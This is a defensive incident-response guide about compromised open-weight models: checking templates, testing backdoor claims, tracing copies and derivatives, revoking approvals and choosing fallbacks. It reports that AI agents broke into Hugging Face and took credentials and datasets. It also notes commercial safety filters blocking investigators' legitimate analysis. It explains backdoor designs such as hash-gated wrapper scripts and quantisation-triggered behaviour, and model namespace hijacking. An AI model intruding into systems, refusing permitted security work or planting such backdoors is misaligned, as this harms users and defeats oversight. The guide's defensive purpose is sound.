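A model's answers depend on its weights and also on its wrapper, which is the templates, configuration and scripts that prepare its input and process its output. So even if the weights had been identical, the firm could not have concluded that the model's behaviour was unchanged. Every part of the Mir2k attack was outside the weights. Düzgün's repair tool removes the hidden program and cleans the template without changing the weights.

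For this reason the organisation should compare the hash of every file in the repository. For a GGUF file, one hash usually covers both the weights and the template. With safetensors, the template is normally in a separate file, so a matching hash for the weights does not show whether the template has been changed. A GGUF repository's web page may also show a different template from the one inside the file, and Hodgkinson suggests comparing the two. Most of the differences in that survey were stylistic or adapted the model to different software, so a mismatch is a reason to read the template but does not prove an attack.

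Reading one file at a time may miss an attack split across several. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a wrapper script, which contains a hidden marker, and a configuration file, which contains two hashes. When the model runs, the script hashes the marker with a secret key and compares the result with the first stored hash. It then hashes its own text, ignoring comments and spacing, and compares that with the second. If both match, the script alters the model's answer after the model has produced it. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

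Arif and colleagues demonstrated this attack on fifteen language and vision models without changing any weights. The attack can change only what the user sees and cannot run arbitrary programs. The attacker also needs some way to put the secret key on the victim's machine, for example as a configuration setting. A careful reader may notice the code even without the key, because an ordinary formatting script has little need to check a secret hash before showing an answer.

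### Testing a backdoor claim

A claim that names a trigger is the easiest to test. The tester should use the exact files from the report, with the same template, loading software and settings. If the organisation runs a quantised copy, it should test that copy too, because an attacker can design a model whose malicious behaviour appears only after quantisation. The test machine should have no internet access and no real credentials. If the model normally uses tools, the tester can replace them with dummies that only record each request.

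The tester then gives the model pairs of prompts that are identical except for the trigger, and repeats each several times because a model's answers vary. The tester also runs the same prompts on an older, trusted revision for comparison. If only the suspect revision misbehaves, and only when the trigger is present, the claim is probably right. If both revisions misbehave, the cause may be an ordinary weakness of the model, or the older revision may be compromised too.

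A claim that gives no trigger is much harder to test. Standard accuracy tests help little, because without the trigger they did not reveal the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built. The tester can read the template for conditions that depend on particular words, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so looking for a backdoor in the weights means trying large numbers of prompts.

If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answer, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind would produce one. This helps estimate how often customers would set off the backdoor by accident, but not how often an attacker would, because an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

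A failed test can also have a technical cause. The report may describe the trigger slightly wrongly, or the tester may have replaced the template that contained the backdoor. No prompt can trigger the attack that Arif and colleagues built unless the tester has the secret key. Even adding a line to the script to see what it does would change its hash and turn the attack off. The right entry in the record is "not reproduced", with a list of the files, settings and prompts used, so that somebody can try again if a better description arrives.

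The firm has no trigger to test, so it runs 3,000 old customer enquiries through both revisions. It finds no suspicious difference, but it cannot explain why an intruder would have changed the weights. It therefore records the backdoor as unresolved and treats the revision as unsafe, though the stealer alone is enough reason to stop using it.

### When the whole hub is in doubt

A report that a hub has been breached potentially concerns every model an organisation has downloaded from it, as with the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face told users that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and that it had checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later, more detailed account,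 which says that the intruder accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

These statements were reassuring, but they describe what the company found in the records it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruding AI agents gained write access to some systems, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users. An outsider has to rely on the company's investigation to know that the agents did not use that access.

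Organisations with their own records could check part of this independently. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. If an organisation had recorded a model's hashes before 11 July, it could download the same revision again and compare its hashes with the recorded ones. Hashes shown on the hub's pages would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who can change a file may be able to change the displayed hash too. For a model first downloaded during those days, the organisation could ask the publisher for the original hashes.

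Given what Hugging Face had reported, suspending every model from the hub would have been hard to justify for most users. The intrusion did not affect copies downloaded before it. Pausing new downloads for a few days and checking anything fetched since 11 July would have been far less disruptive.

Safety filters on commercial AI models may also hinder other organisations' investigations, as they did Hugging Face's. Its investigators first tried to use leading commercial models, through the providers' APIs, to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days that the company said it would usually take, and the attacker's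 data and the stolen credentials stayed out of other companies' systems.

Hugging Face recommends having such a model vetted and ready before an incident. An organisation that adopts third-party models has another reason to prepare early, because during an incident it may not want to download a new model from the hub it is investigating.

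## Finding every copy and every derivative

The firm in the example now knows that the intruder's revision steals credentials, so it has to find every exact copy of that revision and every model made from it. It can search for exact copies by content hash, but to find derivatives it has to trace them through records or examine the models themselves.

### Where copies collect

The internal store is the best place to start, because it normally logs which machines fetched each file. Each of those machines may keep the model in a cache, a folder where software saves downloads to avoid fetching them again.

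Container images are harder to search. An image consists of layers, each recording the changes made by one build step. If one step copies the model in and a later step deletes it, the model is still in the earlier layer. Most layers are also compressed, so the search tool has to unpack them before it can compare hashes.

Notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) usually contain the model's name as plain text. A hosted notebook may download a new copy whenever someone opens it and leave nothing on disk between sessions. Backups are often compressed or encrypted, and a copy missed there can return months later when someone restores an old server.

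Phones and edge devices, such as small computers in shops or factories, often hold a converted copy of the model inside an app. Some stay offline for weeks, so a search over the network won't reach them. The firm can check its build records for which releases of the app contained the model, and its device management system for who installed them.

### How the Hugging Face cache stores a revision

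Many machines will have the model in the same folder structure, which Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes. Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models, all use it. Each repository gets one folder, whose name contains the publisher and the model. Three folders inside it matter for a search:

- **`blobs`** holds the files themselves. Each file's name is its hash, which is a SHA-256 hash for large files such as weights and a SHA-1 hash for small ones.
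- **`snapshots`** has one folder for each revision that the machine has downloaded, named by its commit hash. It contains links to the files in `blobs`.
- **`refs`** records the commit that each branch, such as main, pointed to when the machine last downloaded from it.

The firm can therefore look for a snapshot folder named after the bad commit, or for a blob named after the bad weight file's hash, without hashing any files itself. It should search for the weights and the altered Python file, not for files that are the same in both revisions. The cache stores an unchanged file once and links both snapshots to it, so a search for the unchanged tokenizer's hash would also flag machines that have only the safe revision.

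A search by file name will miss some caches. Users can move the cache by changing the `HF_HUB_CACHE` or `HF_HOME` setting. On Windows machines that do not support symbolic links, the software puts ordinary copies of the files in `snapshots` and does not use `blobs`, so the search tool has to compute the hashes. For small files, the tool also has to follow Git's method, which adds a short header before computing the SHA-1 hash, so an ordinary SHA-1 program gives a different result.

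Many of the firm's caches hold the safe revision next to the intruder's. Deleting the whole repository folder on every machine would remove both, and the firm may need the safe one later.

### Searching by hash, name and log

A hash match is strong evidence, but a hash search covers only the disks it can read. The firm should also search its source code, configuration files, notebooks and build scripts for the repository's name and every internal name for the model, since engineers often rename a model when they put it in an internal store.

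Logs can reveal copies that no longer exist or that sit on machines nobody thought to search. The internal store's log doesn't include downloads made directly from the hub, but a proxy, a server that passes a company's traffic to the internet, may have recorded them. Connections to the hub are encrypted, so unless the company has set the proxy to decrypt them, the proxy's log will show that a laptop contacted the hub but not which model it downloaded.

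Two independent searches also help the firm estimate how many copies it has missed. Suppose the hash search finds the bad revision in 13 machine caches, the logs also point to 13, and 12 are on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 13 × 13 ÷ 12, or about 14. The two lists together contain 14 caches, so the firm has probably found nearly all of them.

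Only the logs revealed the cache on a laptop that was switched off during the hash search. The hash search found a cache missing from the logs, on a server whose owner copied the folder from a colleague's machine and never downloaded anything. The estimate will be too low if some machines tend to escape both searches, as an unmanaged personal laptop might.

### Why a converted copy has a different hash

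A content hash depends on every byte in a file, including bytes that have no effect on the model. As Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe in *modelDNA*, a safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor, or block of weights, with its name, number format, shape and position. If an engineer loads a model and saves it again in four files instead of two, the weights stay the same but none of the hashes match.

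When the usual converter turns a Llama-type model into a GGUF file, it also rearranges some rows of the weights, so a program that compares the original and converted files number by number will find differences even before quantising.

The firm can catch some of these copies by hashing each tensor separately. This works if someone has only divided the weights among different files, but it fails once someone has changed the number format, quantised the model or trained it further.

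### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues' study of 16,977 flagged models shows how many kinds of places a search has to cover. They took their list in January 2026 from a database run by Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. The models were flagged for files that could run code when loaded, unsafe operations that run later, or backdoors built into the model's structure.

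The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and noted which matching projects also published software packages. They then searched Hugging Face's records for child models, using the `base_model` tag, and for Spaces, which are web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public source code | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
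| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories, mostly container images |
| Child models | 136 | 419 children, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The low number of flagged children does not show that the others are safe. The sentiment model that appeared in 449 projects had 24 children, most of which had never been scanned. Only four had moved to the safetensors format, and the rest still used the older PyTorch format. An organisation that waits for a scanner to flag each derivative before acting could leave compromised copies in use.

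Nguyen and colleagues also examined 1,156 Python files to see how a model's name reaches the loading command. Some programmers write the name in the command itself. Others store it in a variable, pass it through a function of their own, or choose between several models with an "if" statement. A search that looks for the name only next to a loading command would miss these cases. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

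The researchers then compared the code with each flagged model's fault and found 553 places where a program loaded the model in a way that exposed the program to that fault. They did not run the programs, so they don't know how many of these would cause harm.

The totals in the table are probably too low. A search for exact names misses any program that assembles the name while it runs, and the study did not cover private code or other hubs. The 419 children include only models whose makers declared a parent. But a mention in source code does not prove that anyone runs the program, and the flags come from automated scanners that make mistakes.

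A company can get around the first of these problems by also searching for the functions that download models. Nguyen and colleagues found that many different machine-learning libraries rely on the same few, such as `hf_hub_download` and `snapshot_download`. An engineer can then read each call and work out which model it fetches.

### Lineage as a graph

Derivatives can have derivatives, so the firm needs to trace the whole chain. It can draw the models as a directed graph, where each node is one exact version of a model and each arrow runs from a parent to a child. A merged model needs an arrow from each of its parents, an adapter needs one from its base model, and a distilled model needs one from the model it was trained to imitate. Any model trained on data that the suspect model generated also needs an arrow from the suspect model.

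To find every descendant, the firm follows these steps:

1. Put every suspect revision on a to-do list and on a list of models found.
2. Take the first model off the to-do list and look up every model made directly from it.
3. Add each of those to both lists, unless it is already on the list of models found. Note its parent and how someone made it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the to-do list is empty.

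Computer scientists call this a breadth-first search. The check in step 3 stops the firm from processing a merged model twice when the search reaches it through two parents. The firm should still record both arrows, because it may later clear one parent and not the other.

Tracing every generation of derivatives is important because a search for direct children alone would have missed most of the Granite family that Laufer and colleagues traced.

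Most records identify a model's parent, but the parent's page may not list the models fine-tuned from it. To find every derivative of a compromised model, the firm therefore has to collect the records of all its models first and use them to list each parent's children.

Some published methods simplify the lineage graph in ways that suit research but not incident response. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge, so that merges do not distort its statistics. A responder who did this would miss any merge whose compromised parent was not the most downloaded. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every fine-tuned model has one parent and that no model in the chain is missing. Neither assumption is safe in a company that merges models and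 deletes old ones.

### Records that supply the links

Training records are the best source of links between models and their derivatives within an organisation. The script or job log for a fine-tune should show which model the engineers loaded and when. Merging tools usually take a configuration file that lists all the parent models. An adapter normally comes with a file that names its base model.

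For models from a hub, the `base_model` tag is the obvious place to look, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that Hugging Face does not verify it. They also cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of the models on the hub had no documented parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several kinds of metadata because any one field may be incomplete.

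The description on a model's page often helps identify its base too. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 links between a model and its base, using pages with the `base_model` field removed. A simple program that extracted model names from the remaining text found the right base in 54.3% of cases, and that base was nearly always the first model named on the page. The rate may be lower for models whose makers never documented a base.

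A tag usually identifies a repository but not which revision the maker used. Dates can narrow this down, since a fine-tune that was finished before the bad revision appeared cannot descend from it. If the dates are inconclusive, the firm should treat the model as a possible descendant.

Bills of materials can record a model's lineage in a form that software can read. CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, has fields for a model's ancestors, descendants and variants. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of an invented text-to-speech model, with its base model listed under `ancestors` alongside a version number and a link to more information. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made this version of CycloneDX, including its support for machine-learning models, a formal standard.

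The other main format, SPDX (2024), also covers AI models and their provenance. Its *AI* profile uses relationships that each have a type, a "from" and a "to", so each one is already an arrow in a graph.

The usefulness of a bill of materials depends on the details people record in it. The CycloneDX example identifies the base model by the version number 0.9.0, but the firm's entries would also need the parent model's commit hash.

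### Testing a model's answers

If nobody recorded a model's parent, the firm can test whether the model behaves like the suspect one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, so it also works on a model that a supplier runs behind an API.

The tester writes many short prompts whose next word is hard to guess, then gives them to both models and compares the first token of each answer. If the models agree on *m* of *T* prompts, their similarity is *m* ÷ *T*. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester needs a baseline from control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the model under test.

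Suppose an unexplained model agrees with the suspect model on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 300. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 22-point gap is ten times what chance would typically produce. The test reports a match only if the unexplained model agrees with the suspect model significantly more often than with every control. The threshold is stricter when there are more controls, because more comparisons make a chance result more likely.

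Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. When the test used 3,000 prompts and had to pick the parent out of many candidates, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives. When the tester already had one parent in mind, as a responder does, nearly all the reported matches were correct, but the test still missed about as many derivatives.

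Using more prompts helped the test find more derivatives, but also made it more likely to report a match between models that were merely similar. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct.

The test can miss a derivative after heavy retraining, or if one of the controls is itself an undisclosed derivative of the suspect model. The researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin.

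*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to identify derivatives using the order of their base model's training data. Later training examples partly mask the effects of earlier ones, so a derivative's output still carries traces of that order. The publisher could use this method, but a company that only downloaded the model seldom knows the order.

### Comparing weights

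When the firm has the model's files, it can compare the weights directly. A weight fingerprint is a compact set of measurements that stays similar when someone modifies the model. Unlike content hashes, fingerprints can be close without being identical.

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA tool reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is 15 gigabytes. It samples weights from the same positions in every model of the same shape, then compares these samples along with statistics such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. A score of 1 means that two sets of weights follow exactly the same pattern, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

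A quantised copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool first had to undo the GGUF converter's reordering of rows.

In a test on models whose makers had documented their parents, modelDNA identified all 13 parents correctly and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. The test was small enough that the tool could still miss as many as one parent in five, or wrongly match up to 3% of unrelated pairs.

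The tool can also estimate which models went into a merge and in what proportions, because most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions. For a merge published with proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and if a real parent is missing from it, the estimated proportions are misleading.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six fingerprints on 56 models from seven families. They counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match:

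| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 8.3% | None |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering leaves unchanged | 6.1% | None |
| REEF | The model's internal state on the same inputs | None | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | None | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | None | 71.4% |
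| TrFP | How much each layer changes the internal state | None | None |

TrFP is the researchers' own method, and the fixed threshold puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher threshold would probably have removed many of its false matches. No threshold would fully separate related from unrelated pairs with REEF, because some unrelated pairs scored higher than related ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data may represent text in similar ways, even if neither was derived from the other.

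### What defeats a fingerprint

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's origin. In tests by Tang and colleagues, PCS stayed above 0.99 for three fine-tunes of a Llama model, each trained on up to 1.8 billion more tokens. After 500 billion tokens, PCS fell to 0.53 and ICS to 0.02, but TrFP stayed above 0.99.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, reduced PCS to about 0.03 or less, while TrFP stayed above 0.88. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that its own method also became much less accurate on language models as pruning increased.

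Someone can also reorder a model's weights without changing its answers. This brought PCS below 0.1 but barely affected ICS or TrFP. An attacker who knew TrFP's inputs could train a model to avoid matching on them, but the model still matched on inputs the researchers kept private.

Deliberate disguise is mainly a concern with models from strangers. The firm's own engineers have no reason to hide where a fine-tune came from, so a quick comparison of weights should be enough for most of its models.

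Comparing weights cannot link a distilled model to the model it imitates, as Bin Adil and Aamir warn, so the firm has to look for records that the suspect model was used to generate training data. Fingerprints may also fail to separate two revisions of the same model. For example, modelDNA reports a tie when a fine-tune matches two closely related versions of Mistral about equally well. The firm could probably use it to establish that a model belongs to the compromised family, but would still need dates or training records to identify which revision the model came from.

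A tool that only reads safetensors or GGUF files as data can run on an ordinary machine. TrFP and the test by Nikolić and colleagues have to run the model, so they need the same kind of isolated machine as a backdoor test.

### What the firm finds

The firm has 18 copies: one in the internal store, 14 in machine caches, two in container images and one in a backup. The first hash search finds the copy in the store and 13 of the cached copies. It misses the cached copy on the laptop that was switched off, and it cannot check inside the compressed images or the backup.

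The firm starts its search for derivatives from both revisions of the adopted model, because some training records give only the repository's name and not the revision. In the first step, it finds three fine-tunes, A, B and C. In the second, it finds a merge of A and B, and a quantised copy of C. When it reaches the merge again through B, it only adds an arrow from B to the merge.

One GGUF file in a project folder has no recorded parent, but its fingerprint places it in the adopted model's family. The fingerprint cannot show exactly how the file was made, because the rounding errors from quantising to low precision look much like a light fine-tune. The engineer who owns the folder confirms that the file is a quantised copy of the merge, which brings the number of derivatives to six.

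| Item | Number | Found by the first hash search | How the firm finds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal store | 1 | 1 | |
| Machine caches | 14 | 13 | Download logs |
| Container images | 2 | 0 | Unpacking each layer |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | Restoring it to an isolated disk |
| Fine-tunes | 3 | 0 | Training records |
| Merge | 1 | 0 | The merge's configuration file |
| Quantised copies | 2 | 0 | A conversion log for one, a fingerprint for the other |

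The hash search for the weights therefore finds 14 of the 24 items and none of the derivatives. A search for the altered Python file's hash may do slightly better, because software that saves a fine-tune sometimes copies the publisher's code into the new folder unchanged. A match would show that the derivative contains the stealer. A derivative with no match could still have a backdoor in its weights, so all six stay on the list until the firm has checked them for the fault.

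## Revoking approval and stopping further use

Formally withdrawing approval changes nothing on the machines that hold the 24 items on the example firm's list. The firm has to stop new downloads, new deployments, running services and the reuse of cached copies, with a separate control for each.

The organization should block downloads of the compromised revision before stopping the servers that run it. Otherwise, a stopped server may fetch the same revision when it restarts.

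### New downloads

Many internal stores record a status for each model, such as approved, pending or rejected. A rejected status should block downloads of the model's files, but in some stores it is only a label, and a script that knows a file's path can still download it. The firm should test the block by requesting the file from an ordinary developer's account.

Approval status has to apply to a revision, not to the model's name. The firm rejects the intruder's revision and marks the one it adopted 120 days ago as pending, because it has not yet checked the takeover date. The six derivatives have their own names and would stay approved, so someone has to suspend each one.

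Deleting the compromised revision from the store may not keep it out, because many stores automatically fetch any missing model from the hub and could download it again at the next request.

The firm can use its proxy to block downloads that bypass the store, provided the proxy decrypts the traffic. Blocking by name misses copies under other names, and any Hugging Face user can duplicate a public repository almost instantly. Blocking by content hash catches these copies, but it requires the complete file, and newer download software may fetch a large file in pieces. The hash check therefore works better in the store, which holds the whole file.

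Even a successful block may not stop a program from loading the model. When Hugging Face's software cannot reach a repository, it can use a cached copy instead, so a machine could keep loading the intruder's revision from its own disk without showing an error.

### New deployments

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can check each request to start a container against a set of rules, a process called admission control. The firm adds a rule that rejects the two container images holding the bad revision, identified by their hashes, and any configuration that names the model.

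The rule can only check what is in the request. If a container downloads its model after it starts, the request may show only a general-purpose image. Rebuilding an image also changes its hash. The firm could close most of these gaps by refusing every model without a current approval, though this would also block legitimate models that nobody has registered.

Administrators have to decide whether to let requests through when the checking program fails, because if they do, an outage removes the block. Laptops, notebooks and phones do not usually start models through Kubernetes, so the firm has to reach them through its device management system or an app update.

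### Running services

A running server holds the model in memory and keeps answering requests even after the files are deleted from disk. Once investigators have taken any memory image they need, an engineer has to unload the model or stop the server process.

Container systems normally restart a process that stops, and many start extra copies when traffic rises. The engineer should therefore first set the desired number of copies to zero. Some servers keep one base model in memory and combine it with different adapters for different tasks. On these servers, disabling one adapter leaves the base model in use by the others.

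Unloading the model does not stop a program that its files have already started. The stealer may keep running as a separate process, so the firm keeps the affected machines off the network until it rebuilds them. It also records when each service stopped, because the exposure window ends only when the last one stops.

### Cached copies

Once the evidence is safe and the services are down, the firm can clear the caches. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes commands for this, including `hf cache prune`, which removes detached revisions (those that no branch or tag points to). On a machine that last downloaded the main branch after the takeover, main points to the intruder's revision and the older revision is detached. Pruning that cache would delete the older revision, which the firm may want back, and keep the one that steals passwords.

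The firm should use `hf cache rm` with the bad commit hash to delete the compromised revision from its cache. The `verify` command does not help tell the revisions apart because it checks files against their checksums, and the intruder's files would pass if they had not changed since the intruder uploaded them.

A single purge will miss machines that are switched off, such as the laptop the firm found only through its logs. The firm should run the purge again whenever a machine reconnects. The firm often cannot edit a backup, so it needs a rule that anyone who restores one must search it for the rejected hashes before using it.

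### Why a bad model keeps a valid signature

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes. If the publisher's account signs uploads automatically, the intruder's revision may carry a genuine signature. That revision will still pass the signature check next year, because the check depends only on the bytes and the key.

A compromised model's signature can still pass verification after the signing certificate expires. Sigstore, a free signing service that some model-signing tools use, issues certificates that last about ten minutes, and a public log records when each signature appeared. Software that verifies the signature later checks whether the certificate was valid at that moment. If it was, the signature remains valid indefinitely.

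The traditional remedy is a revocation list, in which the issuer names certificates that nobody should trust any more. Revoking a long-lived certificate affects everything signed with its key, including the publisher's good revisions. A checker can still accept revisions signed before the key was stolen, if it has a timestamp that the thief could not forge. In the example, the cut-off would be the reported date of the takeover. Revoking the certificate makes little sense if the key is safe but the publisher signed a model that later turned out to have a backdoor.

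To block a single bad model, the organisation can keep a list of rejected content hashes and have its software check the list as well as the signature. The list has to reach every machine, and a device that has been offline for a month will be missing that month's additions. The organisation must decide whether such a device should still load models.

The organisation can also sign its own approvals and have each one expire after, say, 30 days. Machines then stop loading a model when nobody renews its approval, even if no warning reaches them. However, forgetting a renewal causes an unnecessary outage, and a server that checks approval only when it loads a model will keep running that model after the approval expires.

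### What upstream can and cannot stop

The supplier of a hosted model has much more control than the publisher of a downloaded one. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what an AI company can do when a model already in use proves dangerous. It can block some users, limit the number of requests, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. These measures assume that the company controls access, and the framework excludes open-source models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

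The publisher in the example can remove the files from the hub but cannot switch off the firm's 18 copies. The firm does control its own customers' access, so it can apply the same measures to its product.

Taking a model down from one hub doesn't remove it from others either, or stop users from uploading it there. Faisal reported that one of the malicious models Hugging Face disabled in November 2026 was still available on Ollama. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another hub, banned them.

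It is also hard to tell why a page is missing. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that outsiders who visit a private repository get the same 404 "not found" error as for one that does not exist. The publisher may have deleted a malicious model or made a harmless one private.

### When someone else takes the publisher's name

Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts, and Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research team, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker can exploit this. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the original publisher's account was gone. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names on Hugging Face and uploaded a model under the old title, with hidden code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model,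 they gained access to the machine running it.

They also found thousands of public code projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. The danger is easier to notice if the publisher deleted the model along with the account, because downloads fail until an attacker claims the name. It is harder to notice if the publisher transferred the model to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads still appear to work. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model.

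Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and marking them so that customers cannot deploy them. This protects Vertex AI users, but not people who download directly from the hub. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained after they discussed it with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. In 2026, *Your Space is My Zone* still found reuse problems at Hugging Face, including a naming rule that can give two users' web applications the same address.

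Pinning a download to a commit hash is a good defence because a new owner's repository will not normally contain the old commit, so the download will fail. The firm's script does not pin its downloads, so if the hijacked publisher closes its account, a second attacker could take the name and reach the firm the same way. The firm should therefore keep the name blocked after this incident is over.

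### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

A model can also disappear without any sign of an attack. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

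Other events suggested a further reason. Stanford researchers had reported that a dataset used to train the model contained links to child sexual abuse images, and had called the model the most popular for generating explicit imagery. Days earlier, a researcher had also asked Runway why the model was still available. Users deciding whether to stop using their own copies therefore had two plausible explanations to weigh. Nothing suggested that the files would harm the machines they ran on.

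The removal broke downloads and also stopped some users from loading weights they already had on disk. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, can load weights from a single file, but such a file does not fully describe the model's structure, so the library looked up the missing details in Runway's repository. Nair, who helps maintain Diffusers, explained that loading still worked for people with that repository in their cache but failed for everyone else. Nair's temporary solution was to take the configuration from a different Stable Diffusion repository. Users had the same problem when Stable Diffusion 2.1 became unavailable, as the forum thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem* describes.

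Some people mistake the 404 error from a deleted repository for a licence problem. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for a licence reset because the page would not load. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended a copy under a different account.

Many users turned to such mirrors. *Change model repo id*, by the Hugging Face employee hysts, replaced Runway's name with a mirror's in an application's code. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the user flishh, labelled an upload as a mirror of the withdrawn repository. These may well be faithful copies, but an attacker could publish a fake in the same way while many people are looking for a replacement. Users could check a mirror by comparing its hashes with those of a cached original or, if they had none, with hashes from someone they trusted.

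Nobody could take over the old name because Runway kept its account. It posted a note saying that it no longer maintained a presence on Hugging Face.

An organisation can prepare for a publisher withdrawing a model by keeping its own copy of every file the model needs, including the configuration. It should then check that the model loads on a test machine disconnected from the internet. If nobody has alleged malice, the organisation can usually keep using its copy while it finds out why the publisher withdrew the model, provided the licence allows it.

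### Who may switch the service off

The person who notices a problem is often not the person responsible for the product. O'Brien and colleagues describe ways of sharing the authority to stop its use, though they don't prescribe who should have it. Toyota lets any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause the line, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. The researchers also imagine an incident at night in which the leader of the security team shuts down the model without waking the chief executive or the head of security, because the written plan allows it.

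Restarting can require more approval than stopping. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a COVID-19 vaccine trial, but before it restarted, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. The same arrangement suits a compromised model, because pausing most products unnecessarily costs some money, while restarting too early may expose more passwords.

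The firm lets any on-call engineer stop the service. The head of security and the product manager must both agree before anyone restarts it. Contracts that promise customers a minimum uptime can undermine this rule, because staff will feel pressure to restart too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such contracts include exceptions for emergencies.

### What to run in the meantime

Even companies with plenty of warning tend to replace a model late. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code changes replacing hosted models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, the figure was 89%. It was 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, but leaving that service took more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan.

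A late change does not always mean an outage. Reviewers classed 40% of the genuine changes made after a shutdown as repairs to a live product, and others may have involved software that nobody was using. But a team that discovers a compromise gets no notice, so it needs a fallback that already works.

| Fallback | Why it may suit the firm | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older revision | It probably works with the same software and settings | It may be compromised too, if the takeover began earlier than reported |
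| Another supplier's hosted model | It does not depend on the hijacked publisher | The firm has to test new prompts and settings, and may have to send customers' messages to another company |
| Reduced service without AI | The firm can start it at once | Customers have to do more work themselves |

Changing supplier is hardest for products built on fine-tunes. In Kim's sample, the typical application that only sent prompts needed six new lines of code, while the typical fine-tuned one needed 693, though that figure is based on only 62 cases. In 94% of changes, programmers had to edit source code, often because it contained the model's name. Keeping that name in one configuration setting would make an emergency switch easier. Teams whose software could route requests to several suppliers had smaller changes to make, but did not act noticeably earlier.

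Automatic fallbacks can also hide a failure. Kim found silent failures in about 8% of genuine changes. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. Sending a test request to each product after the shutdown should show what customers see and whether the answer still comes from the compromised model.

The firm chooses reduced service for now. It turns off automatic drafting, tells users on screen that it has done so, and gives them fixed reply templates. This still costs about $4,000 a day, but it needs no model and gives the firm time to check the older revision.

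### When continued use in isolation is defensible

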